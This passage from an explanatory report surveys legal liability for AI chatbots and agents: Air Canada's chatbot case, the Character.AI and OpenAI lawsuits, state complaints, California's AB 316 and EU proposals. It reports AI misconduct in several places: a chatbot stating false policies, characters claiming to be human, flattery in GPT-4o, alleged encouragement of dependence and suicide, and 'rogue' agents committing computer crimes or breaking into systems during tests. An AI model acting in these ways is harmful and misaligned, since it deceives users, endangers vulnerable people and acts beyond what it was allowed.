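His claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to Barry Sookman's blog (2024), he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless, that he reasonably relied on the information, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it couldn't explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another.

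Ruth could use the same reasoning if the shop's assistant tells her that she has 90 days to return a kettle when the real limit is 30. She would still have to show that she relied on the answer. If she read it on day 20 and therefore waited until day 60 to send the kettle back, the mistake made her miss the deadline. If she first asked on day 60, the deadline had already passed, so the wrong answer did her very little harm.

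The tribunal handles small claims, and courts don't have to follow its decisions. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that Air Canada gave no information about its chatbot, since the airline might have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the system. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much testing is enough. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot hadn't been developed with AI.

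A false statement by a chatbot doesn't always make a company liable. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a 2023 federal lawsuit. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). This result is compatible with the one in Moffatt's case because Moffatt was a customer who spent money based on what he read on the airline's own website, while Walters complained about damage to his reputation.

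### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations. She alleged, among other things, that many characters insisted they were real people and imitated human habits such as stuttering, and that the company rated the app suitable for children of 12 until August 2024.

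The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app wasn't a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all of Garcia's claims. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff could win if her allegations were true, as The Dispatch explains. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead.

The judge held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Under this distinction, a parent could sue over a missing age check but not over a character's opinion.

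Some features are hard to classify as either design or speech. The reward signal that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025 looks like a design choice, but users saw its effects only in what the model said. A plaintiff would say the training method was defective, and the company would say she was objecting to the model's words. The refund assistant is an easier case, because whether its refund tool checks who owns an order has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

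Google argued that it hadn't made or distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider, but it remained a defendant. An AI developer that supplies a model to another company can't count on getting dismissed from a lawsuit early because someone else built the product.

On 7 January 2026, before any jury had decided whether Character.AI was defective, the parties told the court that they had a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). They didn't disclose the terms, and the agreement still needed court approval. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Other judges can still cite Conway's ruling, but they don't have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned soon after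 the ruling that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope. It also raised the opposite possibility, that such lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

### The suits against OpenAI

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. Many are in California, where a judge grouped 12 cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). This coordination lets one court manage cases that raise similar questions. OpenAI supported it, while two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The order of 3 February didn't decide whether any claim was true, and it paused the cases until a judge could take charge of them.

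*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original consolidation request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged psychological dependence and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expects its October suits to join the group. One of those suits concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

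On 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already begun an investigation, which he widened to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September he asked for a temporary injunction that, while the case continues, would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

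Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately, though they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims and reach different answers.

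The main allegations fall under five subjects:

| Subject | What the plaintiffs allege | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Design | ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability made users dependent on it | Plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases |
| Warnings | OpenAI didn't warn consumers about the risks | Plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases |
| Safety marketing | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and trustworthy without good grounds, and gave the app age ratings of 12+ and 13+ | The eight states |
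| Children's data | OpenAI collected and used it without proper consent or adequate age checks | The eight states, and a mother in a proposed federal class action |
| Agents | "Rogue" agents commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention | The eight states, with a separate claim by Iowa about testing |

Iowa's separate claim concerns how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states' complaints also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in.

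Other suits concern privacy and medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, because staff at outside companies review millions of chats. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

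### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has argued to a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is neither a product nor defective, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument came in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI also argued that it isn't liable when a criminal uses facts its chatbot provides. If the judge adopts Conway's distinction, the plaintiffs will have to identify a flaw in ChatGPT's design apart from the information it gave the attacker.

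Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also says it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known in British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because its staff had read the attacker's conversations eight months earlier. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

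*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued in a California case that the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions. Misuse generally excuses a maker only if it was unforeseeable, and OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning suggests that such conversations were foreseeable. But a court has to judge what the company could have known when the boy died, and OpenAI didn't publish that estimate until October 2025.

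Causation may be harder for the plaintiffs to prove. In an American civil case, they usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If they had only statistics, they could compare the risk for people who used the product with the risk for similar people who didn't. Let *R* be the first risk divided by the second. If the product caused the whole difference, the share of cases among users that it caused is

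1 − 1 ÷ *R*.

Suppose a chatbot's behaviour raised the yearly risk of suicide in a group of its users from 2 to 3 in 10,000. Then *R*, the ratio of the two risks, is 1.5, and the chatbot caused one in three of the suicides in that group. That would be terrible for public health, but it wouldn't show that any particular death was more likely than not due to the chatbot, because *R* would have to exceed 2. Nobody has measured this risk for ChatGPT, so the lawyers will probably rely on each person's conversations, medical history and circumstances. A long exchange in which the model discourages someone from seeking help would be much better evidence than an average.

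These defences are weaker against the states' claims about marketing. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less when the complaint concerns OpenAI's own statements, and a state enforcing consumer law often doesn't have to prove that a statement caused a particular injury. OpenAI could still argue that its statements were true, or that a word like "safe" is too vague to mislead anyone. The states would have a stronger case over a specific promise, such as OpenAI's pledge, which they cite, to devote more computing power to safety research.

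### Rulings so far

By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, whether ChatGPT is defective or whether OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The reported orders mostly concern where and how the cases will proceed. In April, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man's suicide while a state court considered whether ChatGPT had contributed to the man's killing of his mother. The judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). In September, another federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court (Dickerson, 2026).

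A woman who sued OpenAI in April said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within a few days, a San Francisco judge issued a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The judge acted to prevent possible harm and didn't rule on whether OpenAI was liable. The requirement to hand over the logs depended on OpenAI still having them.

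### California's rule and the federal proposals

California has banned the kind of argument that failed in Moffatt's case. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the kitchenware shop were in California, neither the shop, the software firm nor the AI developer could blame a misdirected refund on the assistant's own decision.

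AB 316 doesn't make any of these companies strictly liable. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The shop could blame the firm for leaving out the ownership check, and the firm could blame the shop for switching it off. OpenAI can still argue that a user's misuse caused his death. The companies have to argue about what people did, but the law doesn't specify how a court should divide the damages.

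The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

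Congress could also override state law. In 2025 Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A new override limited to laws written specifically for AI might cancel AB 316 but leave the nine states free to enforce their ordinary consumer laws. A broader one might stop much of the current litigation without putting anything in its place.

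### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the federal government that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what they have to check.

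The Accord gives an injured customer no new right to compensation, but it could affect lawsuits indirectly. A plaintiff might use an auditor's report to show that a company knew about a fault, and a state might accuse a company of misleading the public if the company advertised an audit that never took place. The software firm behind the shop's assistant isn't among the six companies, so the audits wouldn't cover its refund tool unless an AI developer chose to include such products.

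### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people who claimed that a company's carelessness with AI had harmed them. In some cases, a court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output, or ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. National law would still have determined which losses counted, so in some countries the directive might have helped people recover purely financial losses, which the new product liability directive leaves out.

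But the withdrawn proposal would have helped Ruth only a little. A refund assistant isn't high-risk, so she couldn't have used the rule on disclosing evidence. She could have benefited from the presumption only if a court found it excessively difficult for her to prove the link. A log showing order 4417 in her email and order 4471 in the tool call would make that link easy to prove.

On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over reviving liability rules, as Stanciuc reports. The Socialists want the directive back. The Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and their member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right says the AI Act is enough. Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so at least one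 large developer is open to some version of the idea.

The case for covering development rests on recent events. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. If an agent breaks into a company's systems during a test, that company never bought the product, and it can't claim under the product liability directive because only individuals can. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act deals adequately with autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but a fine doesn't compensate the company that an agent attacked.

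The October debate didn't change the law. Parliament can ask for legislation, but the Commission normally has to propose it, and both Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree.

### The refund assistant's five failures

If the shop and its customers are in Britain, existing law settles much of what the shop owes Ruth and Martin, even though no British court has ruled on an assistant like this one.

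| Failure | What the law settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth learns Martin's address | The shop has to protect his data, and he may claim compensation if it breaks data protection law | How much his distress is worth, and how the shop and the software firm share the cost |
| Martin's card receives Ruth's £38 | The shop still owes Ruth her refund | Whether the shop can recover its losses from the firm |
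| The shop keeps Ruth's emails and the note about her surgery for years | A business can't keep personal data for longer than it needs | How long it needs a log that might explain a later complaint |
| The assistant invents a 90-day returns period | The shop is responsible for what its assistant tells customers | What Ruth can claim if she didn't rely on the answer |
| The assistant denies a refund that consumer law requires | Ruth keeps her legal right, whatever the assistant told her | Whether the firm has to reimburse the shop for a claim or fine |

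The last failure has the clearest answer, and retention has the least precise one. The shop can be sure that keeping the surgery note for ten years is wrong, but no general rule determines whether it should delete a tool log after 30 days or 90.

In most of these cases, the law is clearer about the kitchenware shop's duty to its customers than about who pays in the end. The suits against OpenAI probably won't settle who pays, because they mainly concern deaths, psychological harm, children's data and marketing. Even if an American court held that ChatGPT was a defective product, how much the shop could recover from the software firm would still depend on their contract, including any liability cap.
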